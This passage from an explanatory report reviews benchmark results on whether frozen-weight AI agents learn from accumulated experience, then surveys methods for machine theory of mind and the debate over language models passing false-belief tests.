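In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. Nobody tells it how the database is organised, and the names of tables and columns are cryptic. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores

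$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer scores 0. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews, and which column marks verified purchases, needs one query and scores 0.93. A fresh agent that needs three queries to find this out scores 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays. A musical instruments table gets a new name and loses some of its rows, and another table replaces it. Instrument review dates move to new columns, and 30% of the entries in the old column disappear. Some of the agent's old queries still run without an error but return outdated results.

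Asawa and colleagues observed that agents tended to hold on to mistaken early beliefs, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Experience still helped overall, since every system had a positive gain on the database sequence.

### How much the agents gained

These are the average results across all six sequences for the systems that used Sonnet 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with 95% confidence intervals where available:

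| What the agent keeps | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| History, compacted when long (Claude Code) | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| History, compacted when long (Codex) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
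| Playbook (Agentic Context Engineering) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

The best system used the simplest method, keeping everything in its context, and achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the playbook and for notepads with these two models, but not for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history on gain and fell behind only on score, where the confidence intervals overlap. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which has slightly different averages, Mem0 leads on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%.

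The test also favours keeping the full history, because its sequences are short enough for most or all of that history to fit in context. The office manager could not fit its 120 million tokens from six months of work, so it would have to select or compress them. The full-history result doesn't show how well it would do that.

The gains varied widely across the sequences. They were large where the agent mainly needed a good record. In one sequence, the agent receives 90 radio scans and has to report which frequencies are in use, including those of transmitters that are currently silent. A list of the transmitters it has already heard helps a lot with this. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 of 90 points with its full history and 19.8 without it. In another sequence, the agent forecasts furniture sales for three stores but receives only one store's data for the past year, so saving old data helps a great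 deal. Claude Code had a normalised gain of 65% there. No system did well on the medical studies, where the agent has to work out which characteristics affect survival across studies with different patients and variables, although experts judged that the data contained enough information to do this.

### Learning how an opponent plays

In the poker sequence, an agent also gains more from drawing conclusions about its opponents than from keeping a record of past hands. It plays 120 hands against three programmed opponents, two of which return later. Each follows fixed rules that a player can infer from its bets. One calls every bet, so bluffing against it is pointless and betting heavily on good hands is profitable. Another folds too often, and the third bets aggressively early in a hand and becomes cautious later.

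To set the maximum score, Asawa and colleagues simulated an expert who knows the opponents' strategies but not their cards. The expert won 9.49 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The best agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, won 2.86 per hand with experience and 2.37 without, a normalised gain of about 7%. Five of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds over the whole sequence, compared with 317 when it played each hand with no memory of earlier ones.

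One possible reason is that correct notes became outdated. The opponent that never folds plays the first 20 hands. An aggressive opponent replaces it from hand 21, and an agent that still follows its note about the first opponent loses chips. The agent would have to record which opponent the note describes and recognise when it is facing a different one. People in an office are harder to predict than these programs, but their names make them easier to tell apart.

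Records from two other sequences show how agents misuse experience. In the furniture sequence, an agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales, with 228 beds for 2036. Its score then fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, and it decided it had underestimated sales of the bed. It next forecast 321 beds for 2036, rising to 580 by 2040. The agent gave the latest feedback more weight than everything it had seen about demand in earlier years.

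In the medical sequence, an agent could have used its notes from earlier studies when it reached the fifteenth. The new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent didn't see that its notes applied, so it decided that those groups belonged to some other study and gave all of them the same survival figures. Its score was close to zero.

### An exam that also measures ability

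*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments, or levels, in one professional role. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of an open-source processor. It first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes error notices for customers. To pass a level and open the next one, the agent has to meet every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

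Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 did best among 17 combinations of harness and model. With one attempt per level, it passed 42.2% of all levels. In a second run, agents that failed a level were told which category of requirement they had missed and could try once more. Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

These figures mix learning with ability, because no agent repeated the exam without its experience. The exam's own analysis acknowledges that measuring what agents learned across tasks would take a matching run in which the harness resets before each task. The locked levels complicate matters further, since every level an agent doesn't reach counts as failed. Take a system that never learns anything and has a probability $p$ of passing any level it reaches. It would on average complete this share of the levels:

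$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

With $p = 0.75$, that is 46% of levels, and the system would complete $p^5$, or 24%, of the tasks. Both figures are close to those of Opus 5. Opus 5 may still have learned something, because the checklists get longer with each level and learning could have offset the added difficulty. Its pass rates on the levels it reached were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, from the first level to the fifth, with no steady trend.

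The second run has a similar problem, because a second attempt can also succeed by luck. The median improvement from feedback and another attempt together was 5.3 percentage points. Comparing harnesses is more informative. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28% of levels in the second run, compared with 17% for OpenClaw. The software around a frozen model clearly affects its results, though the difference could come from better tool handling as much as from better memory.

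### The answer without the method

An agent's experience can contain a complete method or only a result. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 50 computational problems in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The agent first attempted one version of a problem, then received either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. Next, it had to solve the same kind of problem with new inputs, and it could write and run programs to do so.

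Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after receiving the full method and 6% after receiving only the answer. The other six models also did much worse with the answer alone. GPT-5.4 fell from 78% to 34%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 64% to 32%, and DeepSeek v3.2 from 90% to zero.

The 94% and 6% scores come from two different ways of teaching Qwen, so the fall doesn't mean that it forgot anything. The full method included a program that the agent could adapt to the new inputs. Attempts that ended without an answer, for instance because the agent ran out of its two hours, counted as wrong. A bare answer could still help. On the problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it solved 57% with no example, 74% with the answer to an example and 96% with the full method. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the explanation and the code separately, so it is unclear which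 helped more.

Office feedback usually gives only the correct answer. A partner sends back an invoice with the correct total but no explanation, so the AI office manager has to work out the rule itself. These results suggest it would do much better if she wrote the rule down.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agents learn to ask better questions. They gave an agent seven mystery stories in sequence, with up to 20 questions per story to uncover what happened. On each story, the agent could read the solutions and model question-and-answer dialogues for the earlier ones. It also received the complete dialogue for the first story while working on it, then less help of this kind with each later story and none with the last. The researchers compared its score on the last story with its score on the same story when it had seen no earlier ones.

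Qwen gained the most, rising from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. It was the only one of the five models whose gain had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored slightly lower with experience than without. Qwen had scored 86 when given the full dialogue. The agents did well when someone had already asked the right questions, but most learned little from six solved examples about how to find such questions themselves. The test used only seven stories, and language models played the host and graded the answers, though human graders gave very similar scores in a check of 100 games.

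### A year of running a vending machine

In the third part of the benchmark, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. It orders stock, reads messages from suppliers, fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash. In the harder version, it also deals with refunds, faults, late deliveries and fraudulent emails. Three models completed the year in all five runs with average profits above $2,400: Z.ai's GLM 5.1, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek v3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro went bankrupt every time.

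In the easier version, final profits gave a misleading picture of how the year had gone. Cheng and colleagues therefore also averaged the running total of profit $p(d)$ over all days:

$$A = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{d=1}^{365} p(d)$$

Doubao ended the year with an average profit of $495, but its $A$ was −$10 because it had spent much of the year at a loss. It kept trying to buy or stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of five runs it recovered after eventually finding a way of stocking that worked, and in the other two it went bankrupt. Kimi K2.6 started well but waited more and restocked less as the year went on, and its daily earnings fell from $5.89 to $2.86. GPT-5.4's daily earnings rose from $5.69 to $7.67.

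We can't tell from earnings alone whether GPT-5.4's rise came from learning or Kimi's decline came from forgetting. A business with more cash and stock can earn more even if its manager has learned nothing, and the simulation doesn't have a fresh agent take over the same business in October for comparison. Agents also have limited memory. For each decision, they see only the present state of the business and short summaries of at most eight recent steps. Later in the year, an agent has to rediscover anything it found out in March unless it is still visible in the state of the business.

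### Learning within a single job

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) concerns improvement during one long task. It has 134 tasks from science, software, mathematics, office professions and games, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests and submit drafts for official feedback. The researchers recorded the best score each agent had reached so far. Averaged over all tasks, it followed this curve very closely:

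$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half that level, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A model with a ceiling of 60 points, a halfway time of 2 hours and $\beta = 1$ would reach 30 points after 2 hours, 51 after 12 and 55 after 24. The curve fits only averages over many tasks. Individual runs had long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks, but the averages were regular enough that the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point.

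The shape of the curve isn't evidence of learning, because a best-so-far score can never fall. Suppose an agent learns nothing and each attempt gets a random score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The expected best score after $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{100\,n}{n+1} = \frac{100}{1 + 1/n}$$

This is 50 after one attempt, 75 after three and 90 after nine, which is exactly the same curve with a halfway time of one attempt and $\beta = 1$. The better evidence is that agents that worked continuously did better than agents that restarted from scratch. *EdgeBench* also reports that the learning speed of new models has doubled about every three months since September 2025.

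ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over much shorter periods. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The standard-harness score is the fair comparison with other companies' models, but the higher score suggests that much of the model's limitation came from how the harness handled its experience during a game.

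This is rapid progress at working out unfamiliar rules, and it weakens any claim that language models can't do this. But these results don't measure whether playing one game makes a model better at the next. An AI office manager with this ability might understand a new accounting program within an hour and then have to start again the next morning, unless its harness had saved what it found.

### Faster research, similar results

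Experience can help research agents work faster, even if their final results are no better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind noisy data. The agents usually had 30 minutes per problem. In one condition, an agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, and in the other it started each problem fresh.

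After a quarter of the time, the best solutions from agents with experience scored on average 24 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those from agents without it. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower with it.

Qin and colleagues measure efficiency by averaging an agent's best score so far over the whole half hour, counting the time before its first valid solution as zero. All five agents scored higher on this measure with experience, by between 3.0 points (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 points (Kimi K3). Reaching a valid solution sooner can account for much of this gain. An agent that submits a solution worth 80 points after 3 minutes averages 72, while one that submits the same solution after 12 minutes averages 48. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes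 sooner with experience.

In a further test, the researchers gave agents relevant written insights from earlier problems, mismatched insights, or none. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve their final results. Most of the comparisons use a single pair of runs, so the small differences at the deadline could be due to chance. The time saved is still useful to an employer. An AI office manager that prepares the monthly accounts in one hour instead of three has improved, even if the accounts are the same.

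### Longer jobs, newer models and changing weights

The models' weights stayed frozen in all of these experiments. Asawa and colleagues hope to add systems that update their weights, and Cheng and colleagues designed their rules to allow them, but neither group has tested one. Methods such as self-distillation, which reduced forgetting in small models, therefore have no results on these benchmarks. Because frozen weights rule out catastrophic forgetting, agents that did worse with experience were misapplying what they had kept.

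Six months in an office would involve far more experience than any of these tests. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 poker hands, and the shortest has 12 forecasts. Under the usual limit, the research agents worked on related problems for at most two and a half hours. Only the vending simulation covers a year, but it restricts the agent's memory to a few recent steps. Over longer periods, gains might grow as useful knowledge accumulates or shrink as outdated notes pile up. The results so far support both possibilities.

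These results mostly leave out the newest models. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark still listed the same twelve systems as the original paper, the newest of which was Opus 4.7 from April. The company's leaderboards for other benchmarks already included GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. *Continual Learning Exam* and the research study tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might do considerably better.

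There is also no human baseline yet, though Snorkel AI is working on one for some of the tasks. Until it is available, we don't know whether a newly hired analyst who answered the same 40 database questions would achieve a quarter of the possible improvement or most of it.

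## How can a machine work out what someone believes and will do?

An agent that never lost a note would still need to know things nobody has written down, such as what a colleague believes at the moment. Suppose someone at the firm moved a client's file from an old folder to a new one while Ana was away. The AI office manager can look up where the file is, but it can't look up where Ana thinks it is. It has to work that out from what she has probably seen and from what she does next. Researchers have built models of other minds in three main ways:

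| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A person's actions and the situation | Probabilities for the person's beliefs, wishes and next action | A model of how people choose |
| Recursive reasoning | The same, for people who also think about each other | Probabilities for beliefs about beliefs, and a best response | A model of each person's choices, and a limit on depth |
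| Learned prediction | Many records of behaviour, or a large body of text | Usually the next action or the next word | Training data |

### Reasoning backwards from an action

A planning program takes beliefs and goals and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by running this process in reverse. An observer assumes that a person chooses actions that achieve her goals fairly efficiently, given what she believes. The observer can then infer which beliefs and goals would make her action sensible.

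Ana was away when the file moved, and probably nobody has told her, so the office manager puts the chance that she thinks it is in the old folder at 0.8. If she thinks so, she opens the old folder with probability 0.9. If she thinks the file has moved, she opens the old folder with probability 0.1, perhaps through a slip. The forecast that she opens the old folder adds up both possibilities:

$$0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$$

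Now she opens it. Of the 0.74, 0.72 comes from the case in which she holds the outdated belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides one by the other:

$$P(\text{thinks old}\mid\text{opens old}) = \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 0.97$$

If she had opened the new folder instead, the estimate would have dropped to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

The 0.9 and 0.1 come from the model of how people choose. Baker and colleagues use a rule called softmax, in which the probability of an action $a$ for someone with belief $b$ grows with its expected value $U$:

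$$P(a\mid b) \propto e^{\beta U(a,b)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two folders, Ana picks the better one 90% of the time when $\beta$ times the difference in their values is about 2.2. If $\beta$ were 0, she would choose at random, and we could learn nothing about her beliefs from her choice.

A machine could do this calculation with its own planner, substituting Ana's beliefs for its own, much as Cuzzolin suggests it do with strangers. This works to the extent that Ana plans the way the machine does.

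### Inferring beliefs and wishes together

The 2009 models inferred only goals and assumed that everyone sees everything, so they couldn't represent Ana's mistake. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs that can be false. In its experiment, people watched an animated student leave his office to find lunch. He could see a Korean food truck but walked past it to look behind a building, where he found a Lebanese truck. He then went back to the Korean one. Most observers concluded that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although that truck never appeared.

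Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference for a single action as

$$P(B,D,P,S\mid A) \propto P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid P,B_0)\;P(P\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

The rightmost factor is the observer's starting estimate of how likely various initial beliefs $B_0$, desires $D$ and situations $S$ are. Moving left, the next factor covers what the student can see from where he stands (his percept $P$), and the one after that covers how what he sees changes his belief to $B_1$. The first factor on the right-hand side is the probability that he would then take action $A$. On the left-hand side, $B$ stands for both beliefs, $B_0$ and $B_1$. In Ana's case, the 0.8 covered everything except this choice of action.

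In the 2011 experiment, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with 16 people's judgments of the student's desires and 0.76 with their judgments of his beliefs. For a version that assumed he knew where every truck was, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11. The 2017 experiment, with 73 scenarios, gave similar figures for the full model, 0.91 and 0.78. However, a simple formula based on the direction of the student's movements, with no mental states in it, predicted the belief judgments about as well (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62). It also did much worse than the full model (0.61 compared with 0.91) in a second experiment, in which people inferred where three food carts were from the path of someone looking for them.

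These figures all measure how closely the model agrees with human observers. The student was a shape on a screen and had no real beliefs to check the answers against. The experiments are good evidence that people reason somewhat like the model, but they don't show how often people or the model would be right about a real person like Ana.

The method also needs a list of the possible combinations of desires and beliefs. The 2011 model allowed seven strengths of desire for each of three food trucks, which makes 343 combinations before counting beliefs. Ten trucks would make about 282 million. Exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, as Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2017, though approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

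A language model can shorten the list. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of the situation, proposes a few plausible beliefs and goals, and estimates the probabilities that link them to actions. The system then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the answer is still uncertain, it considers another mental variable or looks further back in time, provided that this reduces the uncertainty enough to justify the extra computation. The paper reports the best results to date on several tests. But this procedure favors confident answers, which can still be wrong. If the language model badly misjudges how often Ana opens folders out of habit, the error will carry through to the answer.

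### "She thinks that I think"

In the food-truck experiments, the student doesn't know or care that an observer is watching, but colleagues think about each other. When Ben's email about the delivery bounced, he thought Ana already knew, so he didn't correct her. To predict this, a machine needs a model of Ben that contains a model of Ana.

The usual mathematical tool for one planner is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes someone who plans a series of actions without seeing everything that matters. The interactive POMDP, from *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), extends it to several planners who hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the layers step by step:

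$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,\ell} = S \times M_{j,\ell-1}$$

At level 0, agent $i$ tracks only the physical world $S$. At each higher level $\ell$, it tracks every pair of a world state and a model $M$ of the other agent $j$, who reasons one level lower.

Counting the possibilities for Ana's file shows how fast this grows. Suppose all probabilities come in steps of 10%. The file is in one of two places, so Ana's belief can take 11 values, from 0% to 100% confidence that it is in the old folder. Ben has to consider both where the file is and what Ana believes, which makes 2 × 11 = 22 combinations. He can divide 100% among those combinations in about 44 million ways, and each is a different belief he could hold. If Ana then considers both where the file is and what Ben believes, she faces about 89 million combinations, and her belief can take roughly $8\times10^{72}$ values. This count covers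 only one file and two people, and it leaves out what either of them wants.

Computing time is a problem as well as space. To choose an action, an agent has to simulate how that action would change the other agent's beliefs. To infer those beliefs, it has to simulate how the other agent plans. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes how planning and inference depend on each other in this way at every level of nested reasoning, down to the lowest. Practical systems therefore stop after a few levels and track a small sample of possible models of the other agent.

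Stopping early can even be an advantage. In a well-known game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player expects this and says 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and says 22, and a level-3 player says 15. A player who continues this reasoning indefinitely says 0, which does badly if everyone else stopped at level 1. The best answer depends on how far the others reason, so reasoning further isn't always better.

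*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) accounts for this uncertainty. Its level-$k$ agent assumes the other agent may be at any lower level. In the number game, a level-2 player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 would expect an average of about 42 and guess 28.

Writing such a model down is much easier than computing it. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a small programming language called memo, with commands such as "thinks", "chooses" and "observes". In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar. She knows he prefers good bars near his office, but not where his office is. When she finds him at one bar, she infers that his office is probably close by, and the next evening she looks for him near there. A few lines of memo can express this, but a single Bayesian network (an ordinary diagram of probabilities) can't, because Zoe's second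 choice depends on an inference she makes inside the model.

### Learning to predict from examples

Inverse planning and recursive reasoning both rely on a designer's account of how people choose. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published ToMnet, a neural network that learns from examples how agents choose. It predicts an agent's next action from records of the agent's past behavior and from what the agent has done so far in the current situation. Because it learns from many different agents, it can characterize a new one from a few records.

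The drawback is that such a network stores its impression of an agent as a list of unlabeled numbers. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, point out that nobody can change the agent's beliefs in such a network and see what the agent would then do. Their own network must pass its information through separate outputs for desires and beliefs before it predicts a destination. They trained it on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe to be closed. The network compares ten earlier walks with five recent ones. A pedestrian who has stopped going to a place she used to visit often may think it has closed.

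This network predicted destinations better than one that saw only the current walk and one that also saw the earlier walks but wasn't trained on desires and beliefs. It did about as well as a network that had this training but didn't have to base its predictions on the desires and beliefs it inferred. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's desires, the predicted destinations shifted to places that suited the new ones. When they changed her beliefs so that she thought a place was closed, the network gave that place a lower probability, though the effect was less clear. Training required each pedestrian's actual beliefs, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulator. Nobody has such labels for the staff of an office. Without them, Doering and colleagues say, it is impossible to tell whether a network infers beliefs or has learned something merely correlated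 with them.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, found a way to train without labels. Their model proposes several possible mental states $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and reinforcement learning rewards it for explaining the actions $a$ that a person really took:

$$R = \sum_i q_i \ln\big[P(a\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i\ln q_i$$

The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to explanations that are plausible and make the actions likely. The second is higher when the model spreads probability across several explanations. In Ana's case, the reward peaks at −0.301 when the model gives the old-folder belief a probability of 0.97, which matches Bayes' rule. Complete certainty in that belief would score −0.329, and an even split would score −1.43. Without the second sum, complete certainty would score best.

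*MindZero* tested its training in a simulated household, where a helper had to guess what a simulated person was trying to do and fetch the right objects. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights sped the work up by 2.3% before the training and 19.1% after it, but only by 5.2% when the training left out the second sum. When 12 human participants controlled the character being helped, the trained model sped the work up by 19.7% and Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The reward still depends on a planner or language model to estimate how likely each action is, so wrong assumptions about how people choose would affect the training. *MindZero* also doesn't cover people who reason about each other.

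### What language models absorb from text

Language models learn to predict the next token of text, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains. They are not trained specifically in theory of mind, but much of that text is about people acting on what they believe. Suppose a story says that a file has been moved from an old folder to a new one. To complete the sentence "Nobody had told Ana about the move, so she opened the ...", a model has to rank "old" above "new". A model that keeps track of who knows what will make fewer errors on sentences like this, so training pushes models towards doing so. It also pushes them towards any shortcut that gives the same word, such as a rule that people in stories look where the object was originally.

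Correct answers on belief tests can't show which of these a model has learned, partly because its training text may have contained the tests. Some critics argue that memorised patterns must be the better explanation because predicting words is such a simple goal. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple goal can produce complicated mechanisms, and that researchers have to investigate a model to find out what is inside it.

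Researchers can use a probe to look for information about a character's beliefs inside a model. They run the model on many stories, record the activity of its units, and train a simple classifier to predict from that activity where a character thinks an object is. If the classifier works on new stories in which the character is mistaken, the activity contains information about the character's belief, not just about where the object is. The model may not use that information, though. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity, for instance from the pattern for "old folder" to the pattern for "new folder", and see whether the model's answer changes too.

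Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) ran similar causal experiments in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They adapted a method from neuroscience that locates the parts of a network most involved in a type of task, and used it to test whether language models use the same parts for theory of mind as for working out what a speaker implies, such as a request to shut the window in "It's cold in here". Across seven categories of theory-of-mind ability, they found what they call "suggestive evidence" that the models do. This makes it less likely that the models rely on a collection of unrelated tricks. But the shared parts might do something more general, such as keeping track of the characters in a text, and the result doesn't show that a model holds a separate record of what Ana believes.

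### Why the same action fits many minds

Different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, so a machine can't always tell what someone believes from what she does, even with better networks and faster computers. In an example from Baker and colleagues' 2011 paper, Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open. He may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box.

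The calculation about Ana avoided this problem by assuming that she wanted the file. Suppose it is just as likely that she wants an old contract that has always been in the old folder, and that she would open that folder with probability 0.9 to get it. Seeing her open it then raises the estimated probability that she is mistaken about the file from 0.80 to only 0.88. If it is certain that she wants the contract, the estimate stays at 0.80 however many times she opens the folder, because she would do the same whatever she believed about the file. When two explanations make every observed action equally likely, Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities.

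The difference matters to an office manager only when it has to predict what Ana will do after something changes. Once someone tells her that the file has moved, she will go to the new folder if she wanted the file and return to the old one if she wanted the contract. Observing her in new situations like this can show which explanation was right, and so can asking her. Otherwise the machine has to rely on assumptions about what people usually want. *MindZero* needed such assumptions too, because without them a model could score highly for explaining actions by proposing that the person wanted every object in the house.

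People are also inconsistent. The softmax rule allows for random slips, but many irrational actions follow a pattern. If habit takes Ana to the old folder 60% of the time even when she knows that the file has moved, seeing her open it raises the estimated probability that she is mistaken about the file's location to 0.86 instead of 0.97. In the 2011 experiment, paths that made no sense for any combination of belief and desire accounted for most of the model's largest errors. The 2017 analysis excluded the five scenarios of this type, but an office manager has to deal with colleagues who behave this way.

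Finally, people react to predictions about them. Suppose the office manager tells Ana that she will open the old folder with probability $p$, and she enjoys proving it wrong, so the real probability becomes $1-p$. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, which is useless. A machine can cause such reactions just by acting on a prediction, without announcing it. If the office manager phones the owner of the printing firm about every late job, he may start to wait for the call before he begins, and the record of his earlier behaviour would not have shown this.

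## Do language models understand that other people hold different beliefs?

To predict where Ana will look for the client's file, the AI office manager has to set aside its own information that the file has moved and answer from what Ana knows. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created the false-belief task in 1983 to test this ability in children. They asked children where a character would look for an object that someone had moved in his absence. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop this ability between the ages of 4 and 6.

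The task is only a short story and a question, so it is easy to give to a language model. Researchers have argued since 2023 about what a correct answer shows.

### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, claimed early in 2023 that language models could pass false-belief tests. For the 2024 version of his study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Each task included control stories in which the character knows the truth. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026), the oldest models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 about 20%, and GPT-4 75%, roughly the level of six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

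Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded in 2023 by making small changes to such stories. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, still answered that she expected chocolate. Its accuracy also dropped when he asked about a different character's belief. Ullman concluded that the model had probably learned how such stories usually go, without tracking what the characters believed.

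Pi and colleagues later defended the models by looking at why they failed. When the models were told that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. The models may have been able to represent the character's belief but failed to infer that she could see the popcorn. This is a fair defence of the models' grasp of belief, but it doesn't help an employer much, because nobody at the firm will tell the model that Ana's office has a glass wall and that she saw the courier leave.

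*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with human participants on a wider set of tests. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, hints and Strange Stories, which are short tales about lies, jokes and bluffs. It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone without meaning to. Llama 2 did better than people at this, but Babarczy and colleagues note that it could have been biased towards saying that a character didn't know something. That answer is right for every real faux pas, because the speaker never knows that the remark will offend. Strachan told the magazine that researchers have no way to establish whether theory of mind exists.

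### Right answers without reasoning about beliefs

A test may have appeared in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Many of the stories in Strachan and colleagues' comparison came from earlier publications, and Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4's training data probably included them. *ToMBench* uses newly written items to avoid this, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on them.

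Newly written test stories don't rule out shortcuts, because they can follow the same plot as old ones. If a test contains only classic false-belief stories, a model that always names the object's first location scores 100%. If half of the stories are controls in which the character saw the object being moved, the same model scores 50%. Shapira and colleagues (2024) compared models that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

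Software can generate stories with less familiar plots. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2024, builds stories from simple actions, such as leaving a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. It tracks who witnessed each action to work out the correct answers, then searches for combinations of actions that are difficult for a particular model. GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories was as low as 9%. Because the stories were selected to be difficult, this figure doesn't show how often the model would fail on ordinary ones.

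A model might also fail because it lost track of a complicated plot, even if it understands beliefs. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) tests for this by asking models questions about generated stories. Some questions are about beliefs, and others are about facts, such as where a character went when two others were in the room with him. Most models did better on the facts, so the length of the story can't explain all of their errors about beliefs. Both generators predate the frontier models of 2026.

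### Strange Stories have become too easy

In one of the Strange Stories, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie. The tanks are in the mountains, and he says so, because he thinks they won't believe him and will search by the sea. The reader has to explain why he told the truth.

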